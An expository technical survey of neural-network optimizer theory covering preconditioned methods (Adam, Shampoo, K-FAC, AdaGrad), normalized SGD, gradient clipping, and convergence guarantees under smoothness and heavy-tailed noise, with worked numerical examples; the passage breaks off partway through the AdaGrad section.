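# Adam, Shampoo, K-FAC and normalized gradient methods: what the theory shows

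## Preconditioners, norms and convergence guarantees

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, a long list of numbers, to reduce a loss function that measures how badly the network performs on a set of examples. An optimizer is the algorithm that makes these adjustments step by step. Because large networks have billions of parameters, nearly every optimizer in use relies on the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. Software can compute the whole gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once.

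Gradient descent steps against the gradient, and the step's length is proportional to the gradient's. Preconditioned optimizers first multiply the gradient by a matrix, which stretches the step in some directions and shrinks it in others. Adam, its predecessor AdaGrad, K-FAC and Shampoo all work this way. Normalized methods keep the gradient's direction but fix the length of the step. The two families overlap. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) showed that without their accumulation of past gradients, Adam and Shampoo take normalized steps, each with length measured in a different norm. It is therefore unclear how much of these methods' success comes from the matrix and how much from the fixed length. The question for theorists is whether anyone can prove that preconditioning does better than plain normalized gradient descent.

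### The update template

Write x for the vector of parameters and f(x) for the loss averaged over all the data. Computing the exact gradient ∇f(x) would mean passing over every example, so in practice one computes it on a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. The result, g, equals the true gradient on average but carries noise that changes from batch to batch. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses it directly:

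x_new = x − η g

Here η is the learning rate, a positive number that the user picks. Most practitioners add momentum, which replaces g with a running average of recent gradients, m_new = θ m + (1 − θ) g, where θ lies between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.9, the average covers about the last ten steps. Averaging cancels some of the noise, but it makes m a slightly wrong estimate of the current gradient because m includes gradients computed at earlier parameter values.

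Fang, Demmel and Lavaei (2026), in *Why is Normalization Preferred?*, write a whole family of optimizers as one formula:

x_new = x − η D m

The matrix D is the preconditioner. It is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that vᵀDv is positive for every nonzero vector v, so a small enough step along −D∇f(x) lowers the loss. Setting D to the identity matrix gives SGD with momentum. AdaGrad and Adam use a diagonal D, which has one multiplier per parameter. K-FAC and Shampoo build D for each layer out of two small matrices, one for the rows of the layer's weights and one for the columns. In all four methods, D changes from step to step and usually depends on the same noisy gradients that it multiplies. Papers that write P⁻¹ in place of D often call P the preconditioner.

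A good D helps, for example, on the two-parameter loss f(a, b) = (100a² + b²)/2, which is steep along a and nearly flat along b. The gradient is (100a, b). Gradient descent converges along a only if η is below 0.02, and at η = 0.01 it removes only one percent of the remaining error in b at each step, so it needs about 460 steps to cut that error a hundredfold. If D is diagonal with entries 1/100 and 1, the first step with η = 1 lands exactly on the minimum. Normalizing the gradient doesn't help in the same way, because it changes only the gradient's length, and at (1, 1) the gradient points almost entirely along a.

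### Three matrices behind D

The D in that example is the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Newton's method uses this D. Each entry of H records how fast one parameter's slope changes as another parameter moves, so H measures curvature exactly. For a network with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025) also note in *Position*, a paper on software for curvature matrices, that the Hessian is usually indefinite, meaning that the loss curves downward in some directions, where Newton's step can move toward a saddle point instead of a minimum.

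The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids the negative directions. The loss is a chain of two functions, from parameters to the network's outputs and from outputs to a penalty. The matrix keeps the curvature of the penalty and treats the network itself as linear:

Gauss-Newton = sum over examples of JᵀBJ

J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and B is the Hessian of the penalty with respect to the outputs. If the penalty is convex in the outputs, as the common ones are, the sum never has a negative eigenvalue. To compute the Fisher matrix, one treats the network's output as a probability distribution over labels, draws labels from it, computes the gradient of each label's log-probability, and averages the outer products of these gradients with themselves. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019)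 explains that the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices coincide for squared error and for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The paper also bounds the distance between this shared matrix and the Hessian, and the bound shrinks as the network's errors on the training data shrink.

The third matrix is C, the second moment of the gradients, which is the average of g gᵀ over examples. Its formula is almost the same as the Fisher's, except that C uses the true labels from the data instead of labels drawn from the model. Many papers call C the "empirical Fisher". Ordinary training already computes the gradients used to form it, and AdaGrad, Adam and Shampoo all build D from some version of it.

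C does not measure curvature. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) call it a noise matrix in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* and give a small example, in which the mean of some data is estimated by minimizing the average of ½‖xₙ − θ‖² over the data points xₙ. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix both equal the identity, so the loss curves equally in every direction, but C at the minimum equals the covariance of the data. If the data spread ten times as widely along one axis as along another, C is a hundred times larger along the first, and an optimizer that divided by C would shrink its steps there a hundredfold relative to the other axis, even though the curvature is the same. Collecting more data does not remove this mismatch. Kunstner and colleagues add that when a network fits every training example perfectly, every individual gradient is zero, so C is zero too, while the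 Hessian generally is not.

Thomas and colleagues, however, found that dividing by C can do roughly what dividing by curvature would do. They trained small networks on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, so that they could compute the Hessian, the Fisher and C exactly. Early in training the Hessian was not aligned with the other two, but soon all three aligned closely, with C larger by a scale factor. The networks were tiny, though, and no theorem backs the observed alignment. Kunstner and colleagues found a plain linear regression, on Boston housing data, where the step preconditioned by C pointed nearly opposite to the Fisher-preconditioned one. They suggest that C may help in another way, since it contains the covariance of the mini-batch noise and so can damp the step where gradients are unreliable.

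Using the exact curvature does not guarantee speed either. Thomas and colleagues simulated a quadratic loss with 20 parameters and gave Newton's method the true Hessian, tuning the step size for each method and each kind of noise. With the noise concentrated in the steep directions, Newton's method reached the target loss in 29 updates, against 2,090 for SGD. With the same total noise concentrated in the flat directions, Newton's method needed 2,663 updates and SGD 1,731, because dividing by a small curvature also amplifies the noise in that direction.

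### Norms and dual norms

Fixing the length of a step requires choosing a norm, which is a rule that assigns a size to a vector or matrix, scales in proportion, and obeys the triangle inequality. The Euclidean norm ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the maximum norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute entry, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries.

The weights of a network layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient, so its size can be measured with matrix norms. Any matrix G factors as USVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal with nonnegative entries, called the singular values. They are the factors by which G stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the Euclidean norm of the matrix's entries listed as one vector. The spectral norm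 is the largest singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of all the singular values.

Take as a gradient the matrix

G = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The matrix stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves the length of (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Its Frobenius norm is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √10, about 3.16, which equals √(3² + 1²), the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

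Norms are useful for optimization because each has a dual norm. A small step Δ changes the loss by about ⟨g, Δ⟩, the inner product of the gradient g and the step. The dual norm of g, written ‖g‖†, is the largest inner product of g with any step of norm one. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) states as a lemma that the best step of norm at most one lowers the linear approximation of the loss by exactly ‖g‖†. The table gives the pairs of norm and dual norm that matter for neural networks, with their values for G.

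| Norm that measures the step | Its value for G | Dual norm | Dual norm of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius (Euclidean) | √10 ≈ 3.16 | Frobenius | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| Spectral | 3 | Nuclear | 4 |
| Largest entry | 2 | Sum of absolute entries | 6 |

The gain of 6 in the last row comes partly from a longer step, so it does not show that the largest-entry norm is the best choice. A step of size one under that norm can have every entry equal to plus or minus one, which gives it a Frobenius norm of 2.

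### The steepest-descent step

Steepest descent under a norm is the step that lowers the linear approximation of the loss most for its size. Bernstein and Newhouse express it as a trade between gain and size. Choose Δ to minimize

⟨g, Δ⟩ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

where λ, the sharpness, sets the penalty on long steps. To solve this, split Δ into a length c ≥ 0 and a direction t of size one, so that Δ = ct. For any fixed c the best direction is the one with the most negative inner product with g, and that inner product is −‖g‖† by the definition of the dual norm. What remains is to minimize −c‖g‖† + λc²/2 over c, and calculus gives c = ‖g‖†/λ. The solution is therefore

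Δ = −(‖g‖†/λ) · t, where t is the unit-size step with the largest inner product with g.

The norm fixes the direction t. The length is a separate factor, the dual norm over the sharpness.

With the Euclidean norm, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds ⟨g, t⟩ by ‖g‖₂ for any t of length one, with equality only at t = g/‖g‖₂. The formula then gives Δ = −(‖g‖₂/λ)(g/‖g‖₂) = −g/λ, which is ordinary gradient descent with learning rate 1/λ. Without the factor ‖g‖₂, the step becomes −η g/‖g‖₂, which is normalized gradient descent. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for every norm. Its non-Euclidean gradient descent moves by η‖g‖† t, and its normalized version moves by η t. Both move in the same direction from any given point, but the first takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks, while the normalized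 version takes steps of size η however small the gradient is.

For the example matrix, the Frobenius-normalized step (before the learning rate and the minus sign) is

G/√10 ≈ [[0.632, 0.316], [0.316, 0.632]]

with singular values of about 0.949 and 0.316. Their ratio is still 3 to 1, because dividing a matrix by a number cannot change the balance between its directions. Other norms do change it. It is tempting to write the general step as the gradient over its dual norm, as Nagwekar (2025), in *Towards Guided Descent*, does, but that formula holds only in the Euclidean case. Under the largest-entry norm it would give G/6, a matrix whose largest entry is a third, when the best step fills every entry up to one.

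Preconditioned gradient descent is also steepest descent under a particular norm. A positive definite matrix P defines the norm √(ΔᵀPΔ) on steps Δ, and its unit ball is an ellipsoid. Islamov and colleagues point out that the scaled steepest-descent step under this norm is −ηP⁻¹g, which is the template with D = P⁻¹. Choosing a preconditioner therefore amounts to choosing an ellipsoid. The normalized step, −ηDg/√(gᵀDg), has the same direction and a fixed length η in this norm.

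The converse holds more loosely. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos et al., 2025) lists about a dozen optimizers as preconditioned methods, and includes sign-based and spectral steps by letting D depend on the current gradient. Normalized SGD is a preconditioned method in the same way, with D equal to the identity divided by ‖m‖₂. Knowing that an optimizer fits this template therefore tells us little about it. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) makes a more useful distinction, that a preconditioner estimates how the loss stretches space while a normalizer gives the update a chosen size.

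### The scale test

Multiplying every gradient, past and present, by ten and checking what happens to the update helps to tell which of these an optimizer is doing.

Multiplying every gradient by ten makes the SGD update ten times larger, with or without momentum, since m is a weighted sum of gradients. The normalized SGD update stays the same because the gradient and its norm both grow tenfold, so 10G/(10√10) = G/√10. Under any norm, the steepest-descent step that includes the dual norm grows tenfold, while the normalized step stays the same.

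If every gradient is multiplied by ten, the second moment C grows a hundredfold because it is quadratic in the gradients. An optimizer that multiplies the gradient by C⁻¹ then makes an update ten times smaller. Kunstner and colleagues observed this on simple regression problems, where steps far from the optimum were almost inversely proportional to the gradient, which made the learning rate hard to set. Multiplying by the inverse square root of C instead cancels the factor of ten exactly, and Adam uses this square root.

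The test scales the whole gradient history by the same factor, so an optimizer with a long memory can pass it and still take an outsized step when one gradient is ten times larger than those before it. The test also leaves any separately computed curvature matrix unchanged. Multiplying the loss by ten instead scales both the gradient and the Hessian by ten, so Newton's step doesn't change. This invariance doesn't fix the step's length. On a quadratic loss, the length of Newton's full step equals the distance to the minimum, so it shrinks as the parameters approach the minimum.

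### What a convergence guarantee bounds

A convergence guarantee is a theorem about how far an optimizer gets in T steps, given assumptions about the loss and the noise. The standard assumptions, which Fang and colleagues also use, look mild. The loss never drops below some value f_min. The gradient is L-smooth, meaning that moving the parameters by a distance r changes the gradient by at most L·r. The mini-batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, and its noise has limited spread, in the simplest case a variance of at most σ². For preconditioned methods, Fang and colleagues also cap the condition number of D, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Without a cap, D could turn the step almost perpendicular to the gradient and stall progress. A condition number of 100 permits an angle of about 79 degrees between the step and the gradient.

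A neural network's loss is not convex, so it may have many local minima, and none of these assumptions guarantees that an optimizer will find the lowest one. The usual guarantee concerns stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero. These include good minima, poor minima and saddle points. A typical theorem bounds the average length of the gradient over the T points that the optimizer visits, so at least one of them has a gradient no longer than the bound.

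For SGD the argument is short. Smoothness implies that a step lowers the loss, on average, by at least η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x)‖² minus a noise cost of Lη²σ²/2. If η is at most 1/L, the term in parentheses is at least one half. Add these inequalities over T steps. The total decrease cannot exceed Δ₀ = f(x₁) − f_min, the height of the starting point above the floor, and so

average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Δ₀/(ηT) + Lησ²

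A large learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. Once T is large enough, the right-hand side is smallest when η is proportional to 1/√T, and it then falls like 1/√T. Taking the square root gives a typical gradient length of order (Δ₀L)^(1/4) σ^(1/2) / T^(1/4).

That is the T^(−1/4) rate of SGD, so halving the bound on the gradient takes sixteen times as many steps. The rate is this slow because of noise. With σ = 0 the bound falls like T^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many steps. As Fang and colleagues recall, no method that uses noisy gradients can improve the exponent in the worst case under these assumptions, though a preconditioner might still improve the constants.

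Those constants depend on the norm. The smoothness constant L bounds curvature relative to the size of a step, so a different measure of size gives a different L. *A Tale of Two Geometries* (2025) includes a descent lemma for a normalized step under a general norm. Without noise, such a step lowers the loss by at least η‖g‖† − Lη²/2. The learning rate η = ‖g‖†/L maximizes this bound, giving a guaranteed decrease of ‖g‖†²/(2L).

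For the example matrix G, the squared dual norms are 10 under the Frobenius norm, 16 under the spectral norm and 36 under the largest-entry norm. The smoothness constant L also depends on the norm. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the spectral L can be one to two times the Frobenius L, and the largest-entry L can be one to four times the Frobenius L. The spectral step therefore has a better guarantee than the plain normalized gradient step, which uses the Frobenius norm, only if the spectral L is less than 1.6 times the Frobenius L. The largest-entry step has a better guarantee only if its L is less than 3.6 times the Frobenius L.

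## Normalized SGD: keep the direction, fix the length

Normalized SGD is the plainest of the normalized methods. It updates the parameters by

x_new = x − η m/‖m‖₂

where m is either the latest mini-batch gradient or a running average of recent ones. The method stores no matrix and has one learning rate for all parameters, so it shows how far a fixed step length can go without a preconditioner.

### Origins

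Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Beyond Convexity*, credit Yurii Nesterov with proposing the method in 1984 for quasi-convex functions. A function f is quasi-convex if, for every c, the points where f is at most c form a convex set. Such a function may have flat plateaus and steep cliffs. In ordinary gradient descent, a learning rate large enough to cross the plateau overshoots at the cliff, and one small enough for the cliff stalls on the plateau. A normalized step has the same length in both places.

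Hazan and colleagues extended Nesterov's result with a short proof. Suppose that x* is a minimizer and that the loss at x is still more than ε above the minimum. Their condition is that moving from x toward any point within distance r of x* does not go uphill, to first order. Applied to the point x* + r g/‖g‖, this gives ⟨g/‖g‖, x − x*⟩ ≥ r. Therefore

‖x_new − x*‖² = ‖x − x*‖² − 2η⟨g/‖g‖, x − x*⟩ + η² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − 2ηr + η²

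With η = r, each step reduces the squared distance to x* by at least r² until the loss is within ε of the minimum. The squared distance cannot be negative, so this takes at most ‖x₁ − x*‖²/r² steps. Since r is proportional to ε, this bound grows like 1/ε². The argument does not use the size of the gradient.

The proof uses exact gradients. For mini-batches, Hazan and colleagues needed a batch size of order 1/ε², and they built a counterexample in which small batches fail. With ε = 0.1, 90 percent of its training examples have slope −0.05, and the other 10 percent have slope 0.95 everywhere to the right of −3. The average slope there is +0.05, so the minimum lies at −3. But in a mini-batch of two, both examples have negative slope 81 percent of the time, so normalized SGD started at 0 usually steps away from the minimum. The probability that it ever gets within ε of the minimum loss is at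 most about four in a million.

### Why normalizing one noisy gradient can fail

The average of normalized gradients can point in a different direction from the average gradient. Suppose a single parameter has gradient +10 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8. The mean gradient is 2 − 0.8 = +1.2, so SGD decreases the parameter on average, as it should. Normalizing a single number leaves only its sign, and the average sign is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so normalized SGD increases the parameter on average. A smaller learning rate slows this drift but doesn't reverse it.

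Averaging gradients over a batch before normalizing helps. With a batch of three, the mean is negative with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the average sign is −0.024, still slightly wrong. With a batch of four, the average sign is +0.18, and the method moves the right way on average. But the required batch grows as the true gradient shrinks, because the noise must be small relative to the gradient. Cutkosky and Mehta (*Momentum Improves Normalized SGD*, 2020) note that earlier analyses usually needed batches about as large as the total number of steps T. They prove that momentum, which averages over past steps instead of within a batch, removes this requirement.

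### The convergence proof

The proof uses the same assumptions as the SGD bound, with noise variance at most σ². Write e = m − ∇f(x) for the error of the momentum. Smoothness gives

f(x_new) ≤ f(x) − η⟨∇f(x), m⟩/‖m‖ + Lη²/2

The last term contains no noise, because the step has length exactly η. For the middle term, substitute ∇f(x) = m − e. The inner product divided by ‖m‖ is then at least ‖m‖ − ‖e‖, and ‖m‖ is in turn at least ‖∇f(x)‖ − ‖e‖. This yields the inequality that Liu and Zhou (2024), in *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises*, also start from:

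f(x_new) ≤ f(x) − η‖∇f(x)‖ + 2η‖m − ∇f(x)‖ + Lη²/2

Adding over T steps and dividing by ηT, with Δ₀ again the height of the starting point above the floor, gives

average of ‖∇f‖ ≤ Δ₀/(ηT) + Lη/2 + 2 × (average of ‖e‖)

Without momentum, e is the noise of one mini-batch. Its size can be σ at every step, and no choice of η reduces it. With momentum, the error follows a recursion:

e_new = θe + θ(∇f(x) − ∇f(x_new)) + (1 − θ)ξ

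Here ξ is the noise in the newest gradient. Let α = 1 − θ, the weight on that gradient. The middle term is the bias from older gradients. Each step has length η, so smoothness caps each change in the gradient at Lη, and the geometric series of these changes adds up to at most Lη/α. The noise terms from different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the total is at most α²σ²(1 + θ² + θ⁴ + …) ≤ ασ². Finally, the first momentum is a single noisy gradient, and its error fades at a cost of at most σ/(αT) in the average. Together,

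average of ‖e‖ ≤ Lη/α + σ√α + σ/(αT)

A longer memory (a smaller α) reduces the noise and increases the bias. Since α is at most 1, the full bound becomes

average of ‖∇f‖ ≤ Δ₀/(ηT) + 5Lη/(2α) + 2σ√α + 2σ/(αT)

Choosing η = √(αΔ₀/(LT)) turns the first two terms into 3.5√(Δ₀L/(αT)). Choosing α = √(Δ₀L)/(σ√T) then balances that against the noise, and the result is

average of ‖∇f‖ ≤ 5.5 (Δ₀L)^(1/4) σ^(1/2)/T^(1/4) + 2σ²/√(Δ₀LT)

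If the formula for α exceeds 1, the noise is small enough that one can set α = 1, which removes the momentum, and get a bound that falls like T^(−1/2).

The learning rate falls as T^(−3/4) and α as T^(−1/2). With Δ₀L = σ² and T = 10,000, α is 0.01, and the momentum averages roughly the last hundred gradients. Most practitioners instead keep θ at 0.9 for any T, so α stays at 0.1. The term 2σ√α then stays at about 0.63σ, and the bound no longer shrinks to zero as T grows.

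The leading term depends on Δ₀, L, σ and T exactly as the bound for SGD does, so under these assumptions normalized SGD with momentum matches SGD but does not beat it. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it bounds the average of ‖∇f‖, while the SGD theorem bounds the average of ‖∇f‖², which penalizes occasional large gradients more heavily. In *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, Hübler, Fatkhullin and He (2024) constructed a one-dimensional loss on which the constant learning rate that is best for the average gradient length gives a root-mean-square gradient worse by a factor of order T^(1/4). This gap is a limitation of the algorithm, not of the proof.

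Cutkosky and Mehta also improved the exponent by assuming, in addition, that the Hessian changes smoothly. Their variant, NIGT, computes each gradient at a point extrapolated beyond the current parameters, x + (θ/α)(x − x_previous). This cancels the first-order part of the bias, so the bias term drops from order Lη/α to order ρη²/α², where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. The method can then average over more past gradients, which improves the rate to T^(−2/7). Halving the bound takes about 11 times as many steps instead of 16.

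### Clipping

Gradient clipping is another way to limit the step. Clipped SGD leaves a gradient alone if it is shorter than a threshold τ and otherwise shortens it to length τ:

x_new = x − η min(1, τ/‖g‖) g

When every gradient's norm exceeds the threshold τ, clipped SGD with learning rate η is normalized SGD with learning rate ητ. Hübler and colleagues tuned both methods to train AWD-LSTM, a recurrent language model, on two text collections. On each collection, the share of clipped gradients rose during training until every gradient was clipped. The two methods reached similar training losses, and normalized SGD had one fewer setting to tune.

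Clipping and normalization are closely related even when clipping is only occasional. *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) compares clipping with a softened normalization, which multiplies the gradient by η/(‖g‖ + b) for some positive constant b. Clipping with learning rate η/b and threshold b multiplies it by η divided by the larger of ‖g‖ and b. Since ‖g‖ + b is between one and two times the larger of ‖g‖ and b, the two multipliers differ by at most a factor of two, and convergence rates for one method carry over to the other.

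### Curvature that grows with the gradient

The standard theory makes SGD and normalized SGD look equal partly because it assumes one smoothness constant L for the whole loss. Zhang and colleagues estimated the local smoothness along the training runs of neural networks and found that it varied greatly. It also tended to be larger where the gradient was longer, most clearly in language modeling. They proposed a weaker assumption, called (L₀, L₁)-smoothness:

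‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖

The norm on the left is the spectral norm of the Hessian. Setting L₁ = 0 recovers ordinary smoothness. The function f(x) = x⁴ satisfies the new condition but is not smooth in the ordinary sense. Its second derivative, 12x², has no upper limit, so no constant L works. But 12x² is never more than 16 + 4|x|³, and 4|x|³ is |f′(x)|, so the new condition holds with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1.

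Under this condition, the safe learning rate at a point is roughly 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖), the same form as the softened normalization. Clipping also approximates this rate, and *Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* (2024) gives the matching settings, a learning rate of 1/L₀ and a threshold of L₀/L₁. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate must instead use a value that is safe at the steepest point it might visit.

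Zhang and colleagues turned this into a separation between the methods. Let M be the largest gradient length among points no higher than the starting point. With exact gradients, clipped gradient descent finds a gradient of length at most ε within

20L₀Δ₀/ε² + 20 max(1, L₁²)Δ₀/L₀

steps, a number that does not involve M. For any fixed learning rate, gradient descent needs at least L₁M(Δ₀ − 5ε/8)/(8ε²(log M + 1)) steps on some loss in the class. With L₀ = L₁ = Δ₀ = 1, ε = 0.01 and M = 10⁶, clipping needs at most about 200,000 steps and gradient descent at least 84 million. By the factor-of-two argument, the advantage also holds for normalized gradient descent.

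Controlling the step length alone, with no preconditioner, thus provably improves on gradient descent. The proof requires its assumption to hold throughout a region, but Zhang and colleagues checked it only along particular training runs. The separation is also weaker with noisy gradients, where they assumed bounded noise and proved only an upper bound for SGD, so SGD may do better than that bound. For convex losses with well-behaved noise, *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀,L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) shows that with clipping, L₁ enters the step count only through an additive term.

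The constants L₀ and L₁ are unknown in practice. *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for (L₀,L₁)-smooth Problems* (2026) estimates them during the run by keeping a region of candidate pairs. After an unsuccessful step, the algorithm rules out pairs that would make L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖ too small. The paper proves that this never discards a valid pair from the starting region.

### Heavy-tailed noise

The assumption of bounded variance may also fail. Hübler and colleagues cite statistical tests on gradients from image classification, language-model training and reinforcement learning, which indicate that rare gradients can be so large that the variance is effectively infinite. Theorists model this by requiring only a finite p-th moment:

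E‖g − ∇f(x)‖ᵖ ≤ σᵖ, with 1 < p ≤ 2

The number p is the tail index. At p = 2 this is the usual bound on the variance, and smaller values of p allow heavier tails.

The standard proof for SGD fails when p is below 2, because its noise term contains the expected squared length of g, which may be infinite. In the inequality for normalized SGD, the error appears only as ‖e‖ to the first power, and a finite p-th moment is enough to bound it. The only change to the earlier argument is that averaging cancels heavy-tailed noise more slowly, so the term σ√α becomes a constant times σα^((p−1)/p). Proving this was Liu and Zhou's main technical work, because the variances may be infinite and the proof can't rely on adding them.

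Balancing √(Δ₀L/(αT)) against the new noise term gives α = (Δ₀L/(σ²T))^(p/(3p−2)) and a bound on the average gradient length that falls like

T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2))

These settings require knowing p, σ, L and Δ₀. Without them, Liu and Zhou simply use the settings for p = 2, with α = T^(−1/2) and, for L-smooth losses, η = T^(−3/4). The noise term then gives

T^(−(p−1)/(2p))

Hübler and colleagues independently proved both rates, measured in the number of gradients computed, using growing mini-batches instead of momentum. They also give a version with momentum.

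| Tail index p | Exponent of 1/T, parameters known | Exponent of 1/T, parameters unknown | Growth in T needed to halve the bound, known / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 16 / 16 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 32 / 64 |
| 1.2 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 256 / 4,096 |

Liu and Zhou proved a worst-case lower bound that matches the first rate and applies to every algorithm that changes only parameters that have already had a nonzero gradient. AdaGrad and Adam are such algorithms, so neither can improve the exponent under these assumptions. Fang and colleagues showed that normalizing after preconditioning attains the same two rates.

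It is still unknown whether any method can reach the faster rate without knowing p. Hübler and colleagues proved that the slower rate is tight for normalized SGD when the learning rate and batch size follow fixed powers of T, chosen to keep the optimal rate at p = 2. Two later papers, *Complexity of normalized stochastic first-order methods with momentum under heavy-tailed noise* (2025) and *Tight Lower Bounds and Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2025), still give a rate with exponent (p−1)/(2p) when p is unknown.

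Clipping also reaches the exponent (p−1)/(3p−2), but the theorems require the threshold to grow during training, so that clipping becomes rarer. Practitioners typically use a small constant threshold, and clipping became more frequent in the language-model runs of Hübler and colleagues.

Plain SGD can converge under heavy-tailed noise, as papers by Fatkhullin and colleagues and by He and Lu showed in 2025, although researchers had believed otherwise for several years. On L-smooth nonconvex losses, however, the proof of Fatkhullin and colleagues needed a batch of gradients at every step. Liu (2026), in *In-Expectation Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proved that a single gradient per step is enough when progress is measured by a p-th moment of the gradient instead of its square. The result implies an average gradient length of order T^(−(p−1)/(2p)), up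 to logarithmic factors, when the learning rate is set using p. Yamada, Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise*, obtained the same exponent for SGD with momentum, and (p−1)/4 when p is unknown. Their theorem replaces L-smoothness with a condition that ordinary smooth losses need not satisfy when p is below 2. At p = 1.5 their exponents are 0.167 with p known and 0.125 with p unknown, against 0.20 and 0.167 for normalized SGD. On current evidence, normalization gives a faster guaranteed rate under heavy tails but is not needed for convergence.

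Normalization also gives stronger guarantees for individual runs when the noise has heavy tails. A bound on the average over many runs gives only a weak guarantee for an unlucky one. With such noise, any guarantee for SGD that holds with probability 1 − δ must worsen at least as fast as 1/√δ as δ shrinks. For normalized SGD with mini-batches, Hübler and colleagues proved a guarantee that worsens only like log(1/δ). Their proof tracks the cosine of the angle between the noisy and true gradients, which stays between −1 and 1 however large the noise is. They could not extend the proof to momentum. In 100,000 simulated runs on a simple quadratic loss, the unluckiest runs fell much further behind the median with momentum than without it.

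### Normalizing each layer separately

The theorems above divide the whole gradient by one number. Large-scale training often normalizes each layer by itself, as in LARS, which Yang You and colleagues introduced in 2017 for training image classifiers with very large batches. For a layer with weights W and momentum m_W, LARS essentially takes the step

W_new = W − η‖W‖ m_W/‖m_W‖

Multiplying by ‖W‖ makes the size of the change proportional to the size of the weights. LAMB (You et al., 2019) applies the same rule to the step Adam computes for the layer.

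Without the factor ‖W‖, layerwise normalization is steepest descent under the norm equal to the largest Frobenius norm of any layer's step. The dual norm is the sum of the Frobenius norms of the layers' gradients. Layerwise methods pass a stronger version of the scale test, since multiplying one layer's gradient by ten leaves every layer's step unchanged. With a single norm for the whole network, the same change would enlarge that layer's step and shrink all the others.

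Cutkosky and Mehta's experiments with NIGT used layerwise normalization and the ‖W‖ factor, neither of which their theorems cover. NIGT reached 70.91 percent accuracy at predicting masked words with the language model BERT, compared with 70.76 for Adam. It reached 76.37 percent on ImageNet with the image classifier ResNet-50, compared with 76.2 for SGD with momentum. They searched over six learning rates for NIGT but took the baselines' settings from earlier work, so these small margins do not establish that NIGT is better. Still, NIGT matched Adam on one task and SGD on the other without per-parameter learning rates.

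## AdaGrad: a step size for each coordinate

Unlike normalized SGD, AdaGrad gives each parameter its own learning rate and lowers it based on that parameter's past gradients. Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, designed it for data such as text, where each example contains only a few of the possible features. A learning rate small enough for common words is too small for a rare word, which may be very informative but appears in few examples. McMahan and Streeter developed a very similar method at the same time.

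### Online convex optimization and regret

The theory of AdaGrad comes from online convex optimization, which is a repeated game. In each of T rounds, an algorithm picks a point x_t from a convex set of allowed points, the feasible set. The environment then reveals a convex loss function f_t, and the algorithm pays f_t(x_t) and receives the gradient g_t at that point. An adversary may choose the losses, so no algorithm can promise a small total. Theorists instead compare the algorithm with the best single point in hindsight:

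regret = sum of f_t(x_t) − min over x of the sum of f_t(x)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed point. Regret bounds also apply to ordinary training on a convex loss. When each f_t is the loss on a fresh random example, the average of the points x₁, …, x_T has an expected loss within regret/T of the minimum.

For SGD, a regret bound follows from expanding the squared distance to the best point x*, as in the proof for quasi-convex functions. Convexity gives f_t(x_t) − f_t(x*) ≤ ⟨g_t, x_t − x*⟩, and the expansion gives

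⟨g_t, x_t − x*⟩ ≤ (‖x_t − x*‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − x*‖²)/(2η) + η‖g_t‖²/2

When these inequalities are added over all rounds, the distances cancel except the first and last. Let W₂ be the Euclidean diameter of the feasible set. Then

regret ≤ W₂²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ‖g_t‖²

and the best fixed η turns the right-hand side into W₂√(Σ‖g_t‖²).

### Why AdaGrad divides by a root of summed squares

An inner product is a sum over coordinates, so on a box the same argument applies to each coordinate separately. Let s_i be the square root of the sum of squared gradients in coordinate i, and let W∞ be the length of the box's longest side. A coordinate with its own learning rate η_i adds at most W∞²/(2η_i) + η_i s_i²/2 to the regret. This bound is smallest at η_i = W∞/s_i, and summing over coordinates then bounds the total regret by W∞ Σ s_i.

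The algorithm cannot know s_i before the last round, so AdaGrad uses the gradients seen so far:

x_new,i = x_i − η g_i/s_{t,i}, where s_{t,i} = √(g_{1,i}² + … + g_{t,i}²)

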